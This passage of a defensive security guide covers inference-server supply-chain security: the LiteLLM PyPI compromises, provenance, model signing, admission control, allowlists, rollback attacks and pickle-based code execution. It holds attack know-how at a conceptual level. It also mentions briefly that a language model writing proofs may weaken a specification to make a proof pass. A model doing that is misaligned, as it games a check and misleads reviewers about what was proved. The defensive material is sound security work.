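The image should contain no weights or keys, because every party needs to be able to inspect it. It receives the weights and keys after it starts, so one image can serve many models and needs rebuilding only when the software changes.

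Small details can stop a build from being reproducible. Compilers embed file names, dates, directories and user names in their output. Python's compiled files normally record when the source file last changed, and so do container layers. A build script that asks for the latest version of a library may get a different one next month. Engineers can fix these problems by setting a constant date, building in a fixed directory and specifying every version.

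CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, is harder to deal with because libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, come as closed binaries. Outsiders can't rebuild them and can only check that everyone has the same file.

When the server starts, vLLM can use PyTorch's compiler and Triton, a language for GPU code, to generate GPU programs, known as kernels, suited to the model and the GPU. Triton may time several versions and keep the fastest, so two identical machines can end up with different code. The image's digest doesn't cover these kernels, but it does cover the compiler that generates them, so a user who trusts the compiler can accept them. The stricter alternative is to generate the kernels during the build, on the same model of GPU as the server's, and ship them as read-only files. This loses some flexibility, but the server no longer needs a writable code cache.

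### A poisoned package

Most of the code in an inference image comes from third parties, and if one of their libraries is malicious, a reproducible build will include it exactly as it is. The best-documented recent case involves LiteLLM, a Python library and gateway that connects applications to many models.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python's installer downloads packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM later named its shared build environment as a contributing cause. A scanner does not need the credentials used to publish a release, and separate environments could have prevented Trivy from accessing them.

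FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the second version installed a file that Python runs whenever any Python program starts, even one that never uses LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it could access Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, it tried to install a back door on every machine. FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM, discovered the attack because a bug in the malware kept starting new copies of Python until a computer crashed. The package had arrived on that computer as a dependency of a code editor's plugin.

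The attackers uploaded their LiteLLM packages straight to PyPI, with no matching release on GitHub, which hosts the source. They never changed the public source code, so reading it would not have helped.

LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the site. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would have produced about 258,000, so nearly half of all installations were taking whatever version was newest.

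### Provenance and the SLSA levels

A customer could have detected the March packages by checking where they were built. Provenance is a signed record of where software was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard that began at Google, defines a format for the record and grades how hard it is to forge.

| SLSA build level | What the producer does | What it guards against |
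|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publishes a provenance record | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted service that signs the record | Changes to the program or record after the build |
| 3 | Isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Forgery by someone who controls part of a build |

These levels cover only the build, so a program built from malicious source code can still reach level 3. A later version of SLSA adds a separate scale for source code, and its top level requires a second person to review every change.

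A provenance record for an inference container has these main fields.

| Field | Contents | What the customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and digest of the container | The digest matches the downloaded file |
| predicateType | Format of the record | The customer's checking tool supports it |
| buildType | Kind of build, which defines what the parameters mean | It is the kind the project normally uses |
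| externalParameters | Settings chosen by whoever requested the build, such as the source repository and version | The repository is the official one |
| internalParameters | Settings chosen by the build service | Usually nothing, but useful after an incident |
| resolvedDependencies | Inputs fetched for the build, ideally with digests | None is on a list of known bad versions |
| builder | Identity of the build service | The customer trusts this service, and its key signed the record |
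| metadata | Build number, start time and finish time | The times fit the release |
| byproducts | Logs and other extra files | Usually nothing |

On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, and this time its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file but never revoked the key. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the path from that key to three stolen GitHub tokens, which work like passwords. The attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*), so the approval step added no protection.

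Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, relays LiteLLM's account that the attackers also pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository. A customer who checked only the signature would have accepted the resulting package. An accurate provenance record would have named the lookalike, and a customer who compared that name with the official one would have refused the package. But Martin reports that the attackers had a token for all of LiteLLM's repositories. If they had put their code in the official repository, every field in the provenance record would have looked right.

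### Keeping dependencies fixed

The simplest defence against a bad new version is not to install it automatically. Pinning means specifying the exact version of each dependency, preferably by its digest, since a version label can later point to a different file. PyPI recommends a lock file that lists the digest of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, whereas the common command pip freeze records only names and versions. LiteLLM's official container was unaffected by the March attack because its dependencies were pinned. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers also published a malicious container in October. Customers who stayed on an earlier version or ran LiteLLM's private enterprise release were safe.

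PyPI also suggests a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any version newer than a set age, such as three days. That would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks, since the October package also stayed on PyPI for only about two hours. Cooldowns delay urgent security fixes, so those fixes need an exception. They also depend on somebody else finding the malware first, and the March malware was discovered because a bug in it caused a crash. Malware that stays dormant for a week could get past a three-day cooldown.

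Larger operators should run an internal mirror, a private copy of the packages they have approved, and block their build machines from every other source. This prevents an installer from fetching a package from the wrong index. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, and people installing test versions of PyTorch received it instead of the genuine package of the same name on PyTorch's own index.

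Each dependency gives attackers another possible way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs. A Python engine needs many libraries, and Triton also needs a C compiler at run time, which is another reason to generate kernels during the build. The build tools need the same care. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that one set of tools for building TEE programs was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network path could have replaced it.

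These problems affect large projects too. In November 2026, attackers published, within about half an hour, two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A customer may also want evidence of the genuine program's quality. The oldest formal scheme still in wide use is the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts in the 1990s. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the exact product version, settings, security functions and operating conditions. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a government body issues the certificate.

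The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Level 2 relies mostly on tests and an outline of the design. Level 4 adds the detailed design and a sample of the source code, and level 7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design. At a higher level, the laboratory checks the vendor's claims more closely, but those claims may still be modest.

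Windows 2000 is the classic example of the limits of certification. In October 2002, it received a level 4 certificate for a version with Service Pack 3 and one specified fix. The certificate's requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and that attackers would make only casual attempts. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor.

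Every patch also creates a version that the laboratory has not examined. Vendors can extend a certificate to cover minor changes by submitting an analysis of their effects, but major changes need a new evaluation. An evaluation usually takes many months, and vLLM's developers release a new version every few weeks, so a certificate for vLLM would apply to an old version by the time it was issued. The scheme makes more sense for parts that change slowly, such as a hypervisor or a device that stores keys.

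### Independent audits

An audit is quicker and can address the customer's actual concern. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite AWS Nitro, the hardware and software beneath Amazon's virtual machines, as a case where a third party verified that the provider's staff cannot access customers' data. Amazon hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, in late 2022 to examine claims such as that no employee can log in to a host machine and that no administrative command can read a customer's data there. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims.

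NCC Group's architecture review is useful evidence, but "verified" is a strong word for it, because software with a sound architecture can still contain coding errors. A code audit goes deeper, but it covers only one version, lasts only as long as the client pays for, and can miss errors. Customers should ask which version the auditors read and how much has changed since. They should also ask for a reproducible build, because otherwise the running software may not match the audited source.

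### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program may do, then prove mathematically that the code never does anything else. A program called a proof assistant checks every logical step and accepts or rejects the proof.

The landmark is seL4, a small operating system kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, including the memory errors that researchers keep finding in llama.cpp. Later work extended it to the compiled binary, so a corrupted compiler of the kind Thompson described could not insert a back door into the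 verified code.

The seL4 proof covers only particular processors and configurations. It assumes that the hardware works, that the start-up code is correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either trustworthy or restricted by hardware. GPUs can write to memory this way, and their drivers are far larger than seL4.

An update invalidates the proof until someone repairs it. When Klein's team changed less than 5 per cent of the kernel's code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying llama.cpp's 405,000 lines would take over 500 person-years, and the proof would be out of date long before it was finished.

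Newer projects therefore verify only the part that enforces isolation. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University reorganised KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so that a core of about 3,800 lines protects each virtual machine's data even if the rest of KVM is compromised. Verifying the core took about two person-years. In December 2025, Amazon announced a formally verified component that separates virtual machines on its Graviton5 processors. Both projects follow Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

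### Cheaper proofs

AI is well suited to writing proofs because the proof assistant rejects invalid ones. Users need to trust only the checker and the statement it checked, not the model. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a general proof assistant. Most of the tasks were short, so the results can't be used directly to estimate the cost of verifying a kernel, but models have become much stronger since.

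The largest saving will probably come from updates. If a model can repair a broken proof overnight, developers can patch a verified component at a normal pace, which has never been practical.

People still have to decide what to prove. seL4's specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and it could have contained a mistake even if the proof was valid. Models add another risk, because a model pushed to finish a proof may weaken the specification or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. Reviewers therefore need to read the final statement of what was proved and the list of assumptions, even if they never read the proof.

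For a company that serves language models, the best place to start is the code around the engine. The gateway's list of permitted paths and the harness's check on tool calls are short programs, and their owners can write down fairly precisely what each must reject.

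## Signing code and model files, and refusing what fails the check

A company that has chosen an engine and weights it trusts still has to make sure that only those run on its servers. Companies usually do this with digital signatures, but a signature has no effect by itself. Somebody has to guard the signing key, and a program on the receiving side has to check that the signature comes from the right signer and be able to block whatever fails.

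### Keys that last for years

Traditionally, a software publisher creates a key pair and keeps the private key for years. A certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities, signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to that publisher. The publisher signs the digest of each release and ships the certificate with it. Most publishers also send the digest to a timestamping service, which signs a record of the time so that the signature stays valid after the certificate expires.

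Anyone who copies the private key can sign as the publisher. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for an open-source model-signing tool, demonstrates it with a private key in an ordinary, unencrypted file. That is fine for a demonstration, but on a build server any malicious dependency could read the file. A hardware security module is safer because it creates the key internally and signs digests on request without ever releasing the key. The tool supports such devices, but it also lets operators type the device's PIN into the command, where an intruder on the same machine may be able to read it.

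Storing a signing key in hardware prevents an attacker from copying the key but not from using it. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the company's builds, and its normal release process signed the result, which would also have happened with the key in hardware. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), incorrectly cites the attack as a case of leaked keys. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) describes malware that infects developers' computers and copies itself into the programs they compile and sign. Starting from 180 developers' machines, its variants could reach 93,016 others.

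A separate signing service should therefore control access to the signing device. The service can refuse to sign any file that lacks a good provenance record or a second person's approval, and the build machine should have no other way to reach the key.

### Signing with an account instead of a stored key

Sigstore, the project behind the model-signing tool, replaces the long-lived key with one that is used for only one signature, a method known as keyless signing.

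1. The signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token, a signed statement of who logged in. An automated build gets its token from the build service.
2. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate expires within minutes.
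4. The program signs the file's digest and discards the private key.
5. The program adds the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

According to Sigstore, a customer's verifier then checks the signature against the file, the certificate against Sigstore's root of trust, the log for a matching entry, and the identity in the certificate against the one the customer expects. It should also confirm that the time in the log falls within the few minutes when the certificate was valid.

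The expected identity matters most, because anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. For a build on GitHub, the identity is a string that includes the repository, the build script and the branch. A customer can accept only signatures from one build script in one repository, so a copy of the project in a stranger's repository will fail the check.

Keyless signing shifts the risk from keys to accounts. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, someone who takes over a signer's account can get a genuine certificate in the signer's name. Verifiers should reject any certificate missing from a public log, so the attacker's certificate has to appear there to be accepted. But Fulcio, which issues the certificates, does not monitor the log for misuse. Account owners have to do that, and if nobody does, even misconduct by Sigstore's own services might go unnoticed.

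Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* recommends a free program that runs on GitHub and monitors the signing log. Every organisation that signs models should run something like it, with an alert for any signature that doesn't match a planned release. The log also exposes an insider who signs a model in the company's name without permission. Monitoring is often too slow to prevent harm, though. The malicious LiteLLM packages of March and October 2026 were each online for only about two hours, so a daily check of the log would probably have come too late.

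Many projects use Sigstore, including PyPI and Kubernetes, but developers interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) still found parts of it awkward. Companies that don't want their release activity in a public log can run a private copy of the service, but then outsiders can't watch the log.

### One signature for a whole model

An open-weight model usually comes as a directory containing dozens of weight files, a configuration file, the tokeniser's vocabulary and the template that marks each speaker's text. CoSAI warns that signing these files separately would complicate checking and let them become mismatched. For example, the tokeniser could come from one release and the weights from another, and every file could still have a valid signature.

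The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, solves this with one signature for the whole set. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published it in June 2025. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change or repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature file has four layers.

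| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Manifest | The path and digest of every file in the model |
| Statement | A standard wrapper, called in-toto, that identifies the list as a model signature and leaves room for other claims |
| Envelope | The signature over the statement |
| Bundle | The certificate or other material needed to check the signature, and for keyless signing, proof of the log entry |

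OMS works with keyless signing, company certificates or plain key pairs, so an organisation can keep its existing keys.

The publisher decides which files go into the manifest, and any file left out can be changed without failing the check. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and auxiliary files around a model. Signing only the weights did not stop it, because people routinely edit those other files after signing. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at inference time blocks the attack completely, but an operator who changes even one line of a template then has to sign the release again.

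When an engine loads an adapter made by fine-tuning, the base model's signature remains valid but doesn't cover the adapter. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that an adapter needs its own measurement, cryptographically tied to the base model. The adapter's signed statement can include a single digest for the entire base model, which CoSAI suggests computing from the manifest. The engine's loader can then refuse to combine the adapter with any other base.

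### Checking a 700-gigabyte model

Suppose a model consists of 140 weight files of 5 gigabytes each, and one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes a second. One core would need 350 seconds to hash the whole model. Because the manifest has a separate digest for each file, 16 cores can hash different files at once and finish in about 22 seconds.

That assumes the storage can supply 32 gigabytes a second. With a single drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second, the job takes 100 seconds however many cores are free. Extra cores also don't help if the publisher ships the weights as one file, because SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end. The model-signing tool can therefore hash a large file in pieces, called shards. With 1-gigabyte shards, the digests for the model take up about 22 kilobytes.

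To verify the model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The table shows the results in several cases.

| What happened | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest | Signer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | All match | Expected | Load |
| One byte of one weight file changed | Valid | One digest differs | Expected | Refuse |
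| An attacker changed the byte and edited the manifest to match | Invalid | All match | Cannot be established | Refuse |
| Someone added a Python file | Valid | All listed files match, but one file is not on the list | Expected | Refuse |
| An attacker changed the model and signed it with another account | Valid | All match | Not expected | Refuse |

A verifier that checked only the digests on the list would miss the added file, because all of those digests are correct. The tool compares the complete lists and reports a mismatch. But users can exclude paths from the comparison, and an attacker can hide a file in any excluded directory, so exclusions should be few and specific. IBM's *Signature verification*, which explains how to check the company's Granite models, excludes only two items, both of which belong to Git.

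The changed model with an attacker's signature passes every mathematical test. Only comparing the signer's identity with the expected one catches it, so the tool has no default setting for verification and the user must specify whom to trust. IBM's instructions specify both the account, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and IBM's own login service. The service matters because a careless or dishonest login provider could vouch for an address that belongs to someone else.

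### When to do the hashing

Operators might skip verification if it slowed every start. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the delay on files the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Downloading 140 gigabytes took about 37 minutes on the test machine. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent, because the processor could hash much faster than the disk could write. Hashing the files after the download instead added 53 per cent, because the machine had to read them all back from disk. The test covered only digests. Checking the signature takes extra time, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

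Hashing during the download leaves time for another program on the machine to change a file after the verifier has approved it. CoSAI recommends checking again just before the engine loads the model into memory, which on Kliukovkin's slow disk would bring back much of the delay. A reasonable compromise is to hash during the download, then give the engine read-only access and block all other programs from writing to the files. If the machine keeps the model for weeks, an occasional full check takes little time by comparison.

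### How far signing has spread

CoSAI describes three stages of adoption. In the first, a producer signs the finished model as a single object, and the signature shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since. In the second, signatures form a chain, so a customer can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and other inputs. In the third, the producer also signs structured claims about how it made and tested the model, and the customer's systems automatically check those claims against rules, for example to reject any model trained on a forbidden dataset.

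Most signatures that model hubs offer today are at the first stage. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but its security documentation describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. The catalogue also includes copies of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on one of these shows that NVIDIA released the copy, not that the original developer did.

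Google tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and displays the result to visitors. This is convenient but weakens one of the main benefits of signing. According to CoSAI, a compromised hub cannot alter a model unnoticed when the producer signs it. If the hub signs the models and also confirms uploaders' identities, an intruder who controls the hub can sign an altered model in any uploader's name.

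IBM calls its signatures for Granite experimental. Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of open models. The security features in its *Hub documentation* include malware scanners and signed commits, which show who changed a repository, but not OMS signing. Publishers can still upload a signature file with the model, but customers have to know it exists and check it themselves.

Signing is more established for software containers than for model weights. NVIDIA signs its inference containers, and Hugging Face signs those it offers to Dell's customers. Many operators can therefore verify the signature on their inference engine, but have only a digest to check the weights against. A digest is adequate if it came from a trustworthy source.

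### Refusing at deployment

Signing files helps only if something refuses the files that fail the check, and in many deployments nothing does. NVIDIA's inference containers automatically compare downloaded model files with stored checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a manual procedure for checking the signature. The customer looks up the model's version inside the container, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification tool. This checks a separate download, so the customer still has to make sure that the container loads the same files. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service, as the model does, so an intruder there could replace both. Customers can reduce this risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it by another route and keeping it for later checks.

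Companies that run many servers need an automatic check. In Kubernetes, an admission controller can examine each request to start a container and block it if the image has no acceptable signature. The request should identify the image by its digest, because whoever controls the image store can move a tag such as "latest" to another image. If the tag moves after the controller checks it, a machine may fetch a different image from the one that was checked. The example in NVIDIA's instructions uses the "latest" tag, but production systems should use a digest instead.

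Admission control can miss tampered weights. Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe normally starts a small program that downloads the model from storage after the admission controller has made its decision. The controller receives the model's address but not its files, so an attacker who takes over the storage can replace the model, and the approved engine will load it.

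Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program do the checking, since every byte passes through it. In the proposal's "enforce" mode, the engine doesn't start if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. This strictness is useful because an attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature as easily as replace a model. Refusing to start lets that attacker keep the service offline, but that is usually better than running a tampered model. In "warn" mode, the engine starts anyway and the system records the problem. Kliukovkin intends that mode only for a limited transition period and warns operators not to count it as protection.

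Teams that can't wait for KServe can add Sigstore's model validation operator, a Kubernetes add-on that checks a model's signature before the workload starts. It checks only the workloads that someone has marked, so a model goes unchecked if they forget to mark its workload.

Another solution is to package the weights as a container image, which Kubernetes can now attach to a running container as a read-only volume. The admission controller can then check the weights like any other image, although current controllers need extra configuration to find the image reference. This approach also speeds up most starts. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first start with a 140-gigabyte model took about twice as long as with an ordinary download, but later starts on the same machine took 12 seconds instead of 41 minutes because the machine kept a copy. The time saved may persuade operators who would not adopt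 this approach for security alone.

### Google's version

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the best-documented large system of this kind. Borg is the software that runs most of Google's services, and each service has an identity that lets it read particular data. Before starting a program under one of these identities, Borg checks the program against that service's policy. By default, the code must come from Google's main repository, where a second engineer normally has to approve every change, and a trusted build system must have compiled it. Programs started by employees who are authorized to run the service go through the same check.

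A program that fails the check does not receive the cryptographic credentials for the service's identity. This makes the check hard to avoid, because even an employee who started the program another way would have no access to the data. An inference service could do the same by releasing the key that decrypts the weights only to an approved engine.

Google also checks running programs against current policy at least once a day, to catch any that were acceptable when they started but no longer are. In an emergency, an engineer can override the block by giving a written reason, and Borg then alerts the security team and the service's owners. Any such system needs an override, because otherwise people will disable the check during the first serious outage. But an attacker can use the override too, so somebody has to follow up every alert.

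The system has two gaps that matter for language models. Google says it often can't review every change to outside code the way it reviews changes to its own, and most companies' inference engines are outside code. Google also makes exceptions for experimental machine-learning code, which changes too fast for human review, and relies instead on other controls that the document doesn't specify. Google still uses the system, as Lees and Chuvakin (2025) confirm.

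Two-person approval works only if the approvals are independent. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers used stolen tokens to give both. Approvers should confirm each release with a physical security key that requires a touch, so that a stolen token is not enough.

### Allowlists and the interpreter problem

Checks at deployment don't catch programs added later. An intruder who exploits a bug in the engine may download a new program and start it on the same machine. With allowlisting, the operating system compares each program's digest or signature with an approved list every time the program starts, and blocks any that don't match. Windows offers this as App Control, and Linux has several tools for it, including fapolicyd.

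Allowlisting is unpopular on office computers because people constantly need new software. An inference server runs the same few programs for months, so its allowlist is short and a blocked program probably indicates a real problem.

Interpreters are the main weakness of an allowlist. When Python runs a script, the operating system starts the Python program, which is on the list, and Python then reads the script as ordinary data. An intruder who can write a text file can therefore run any code without starting an unapproved program. An allowlist that covered only programs would not have blocked the start-up file in the March LiteLLM package. vLLM is written largely in Python, so a list that ignores scripts leaves most of its code unchecked.

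The simplest defence is for operators to remove every interpreter and shell that the server doesn't need. This may be practical for llama.cpp, which is a compiled program. vLLM needs Python, so its operators should put all the scripts in a read-only image, verify the image as a whole, and prevent the engine's account from writing to any directory Python loads code from. Linux also now lets an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script has permission to run, but the interpreter's developers must add this check.

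Python can still run code typed directly into the command that starts it. Google therefore reviews each program's command-line settings the same way it reviews the program's code. The same review would help with vLLM, where one setting controls whether it runs Python code that comes with a model.

An allowlist can do little to secure a tool built to run programs the model has just written. No one can approve those programs in advance, so the tool's safety depends on the sandbox.

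### Stolen keys and late revocation

Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, so their signatures were valid. Kim and colleagues showed that ordinary criminals also signed malware with stolen keys. Among 325 samples of signed Windows malware, they found 189 with correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Attackers had probably stolen the keys for 72 of these certificates. They had obtained another 27 certificates by posing as real companies or setting up shell companies.

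The other 136 samples had faulty signatures, but even those were useful to attackers. The researchers copied signatures from legitimate programs onto five known pieces of ransomware, so the signatures did not match the files. Yet 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least some of the altered samples, apparently because they found a signature and did not check it properly.

When a signing key is stolen, the standard remedy is for the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, announcing that people should no longer trust it. Timestamps make it difficult to choose the revocation date. Suppose a thief signs malware on 1 March and the publisher notices on 1 June. If the authority revokes the certificate from 1 June, the malware's signature remains valid because its timestamp is earlier. Revoking from 1 March invalidates that signature, but also everything the publisher properly signed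 during those three months. The revocation after Stuxnet invalidated legitimate programs for this reason.

Authorities often set the wrong revocation date or never revoke the certificate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, studied 11,797 certificates that had signed malware and found that authorities had revoked only 2,072 of them, or 17.6 per cent. Of 1,354 revoked certificates linked to timestamped malicious files, 322 had revocation dates too late to cover all the abuse. Some certificates can no longer be revoked, because Windows by default requires the revocation notice to be signed with the same key that issued the certificate, and the authority may have to destroy that key once the key's own certificate expires. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,789 of these "ghost certificates".

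Revocation notices also have to reach the machines that need them. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *The Broken Shield* that distribution failures left computers trusting revoked certificates.

These figures come from Windows, which accepts certificates that many authorities issue to huge numbers of publishers. An inference operator can do much better by accepting only the few signers it uses. Most certificates from impostors and shell companies would then be useless to an attacker. If an accepted signer loses a key, the operator can remove that signer immediately, without waiting for an authority. It can then approve the known good files by digest until the signer has a new key. The operator should also recheck everything already running after the removal, as Google does daily.

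Sigstore's short-lived certificates avoid most of this, because a key that exists for only a few seconds is very hard to steal. But if an attacker uses a stolen account to sign a file, the signature remains valid indefinitely, because the log records that the certificate was current at the time of signing. The operator therefore needs a separate list of digests to reject.

### Genuine software that is out of date

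In a rollback attack, an intruder gets past signature checks by deploying an old, vulnerable version that was properly signed. For example, vLLM versions before 0.22.0 let callers bypass the API key. If a company has signed every engine image it ever deployed, an intruder who can choose which image runs can bring back version 0.21. The signature is valid, the signer is the expected one and every digest matches, but callers can bypass the API key again.

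Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage for model weights could supply an older version of a model, or a completely different model, as long as the same publisher signed it. A check of only the signer's identity would accept either, so the policy should also specify the model's name and version.

The strictest defence against rollback is to approve one exact digest for each component, which rules out every other version. The list of approved digests must then be updated with each release. An attacker who can edit the list can approve any version, so changes to it should require two people's approval. A looser rule is to set a minimum version, such as vLLM 0.22.0, and raise it whenever a serious fix comes out. The verifier must read the version from signed information, because an attacker can rename a file or move a tag.

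An attacker can also hide new versions from a server by blocking its updates. The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its root keys, counters this with short-lived signed lists of current versions. A server that can't get a fresh list can detect a problem, but it can't distinguish an attack from a network failure.

Operators sometimes need to go back to an older version, for example because a new release crashes or gives worse answers. A minimum version lets them do this without an emergency override, as long as the older release has all the important fixes.

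## Loading model files without running hidden code

A properly signed model file can still be dangerous to open. Some model formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program that opens the file runs those instructions before the model generates any text. An attacker who gets someone to open such a file can read or change anything that person's account can.

### Pickle files contain instructions

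Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk. PyTorch uses it by default, usually inside a ZIP archive, and model files ending in .bin, .pt, .pth or .ckpt are often pickles.

A pickle is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. Python carries out the steps on a small virtual machine that keeps its working values in a stack, adding and removing them at the top. To restore a matrix of weights, the steps might be:

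1. Find the function with a given name in a given Python library, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the matrix's shape and number type on the stack.
3. Take the function and those values off the stack, call the function with the values, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Pickle needs this flexibility because Python programmers can define any kind of object. But the first step accepts the name of almost any function on the machine, including functions that run shell commands. The third step calls that function during loading, so it is too late for a program to check afterwards whether it received a proper model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. The danger also affects engines whose processes send each other pickled messages over a network.

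*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib, dill and HDF5 among other formats in which an attacker can plant code that runs when the file is loaded.

### Safetensors files contain only numbers and labels

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A file has three parts.

| Part | Length | Contents |
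|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | A whole number, N |
| Header | N bytes | The name, number type, shape, start and end of each tensor (a block of weights), written as JSON text |
| Data | The rest of the file | The raw numbers |

Suppose a file holds one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each. The header gives its start as 0 and its end as 33,554,432, counted in bytes from the beginning of the data. The loader multiplies 4,096 by 4,096 by 2 and checks that the result matches the range and that the file is long enough. It then copies the numbers into memory without following any instructions or looking up any functions from the file.

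Safetensors stores only tensors, so the code that describes how to combine them has to come from somewhere else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the user then has to trust that code instead. If it comes from a stranger, loading the model is no safer than loading a pickle.

### Code and configuration files beside the weights

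Engines include code for common model designs. For a new design, the publisher often puts Python files in the same repository as the weights, and Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs them if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. The files run with all the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of those models generate text, so people who run language models are the most likely to encounter this option.

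Model scanners don't help much with code that runs during loading. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and similar tools on the repositories and found nothing in that code, because these tools mainly inspect saved model files. Bandit, which checks Python source code, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories, but most of its findings concerned a harmless programming habit. Somebody has to read the code, and the operator should then pin the version that person approved.

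Loading a model can run hidden code even when its configuration file contains only text. Digregorio and colleagues studied Keras, a machine-learning library whose model files include a JSON description of each layer. Keras has a "safe mode" meant to block hidden code, but the researchers found that the description could name an ordinary Python function instead of a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Keras's developers then restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, but the researchers used functions inside Keras to switch safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting for files in its older format.

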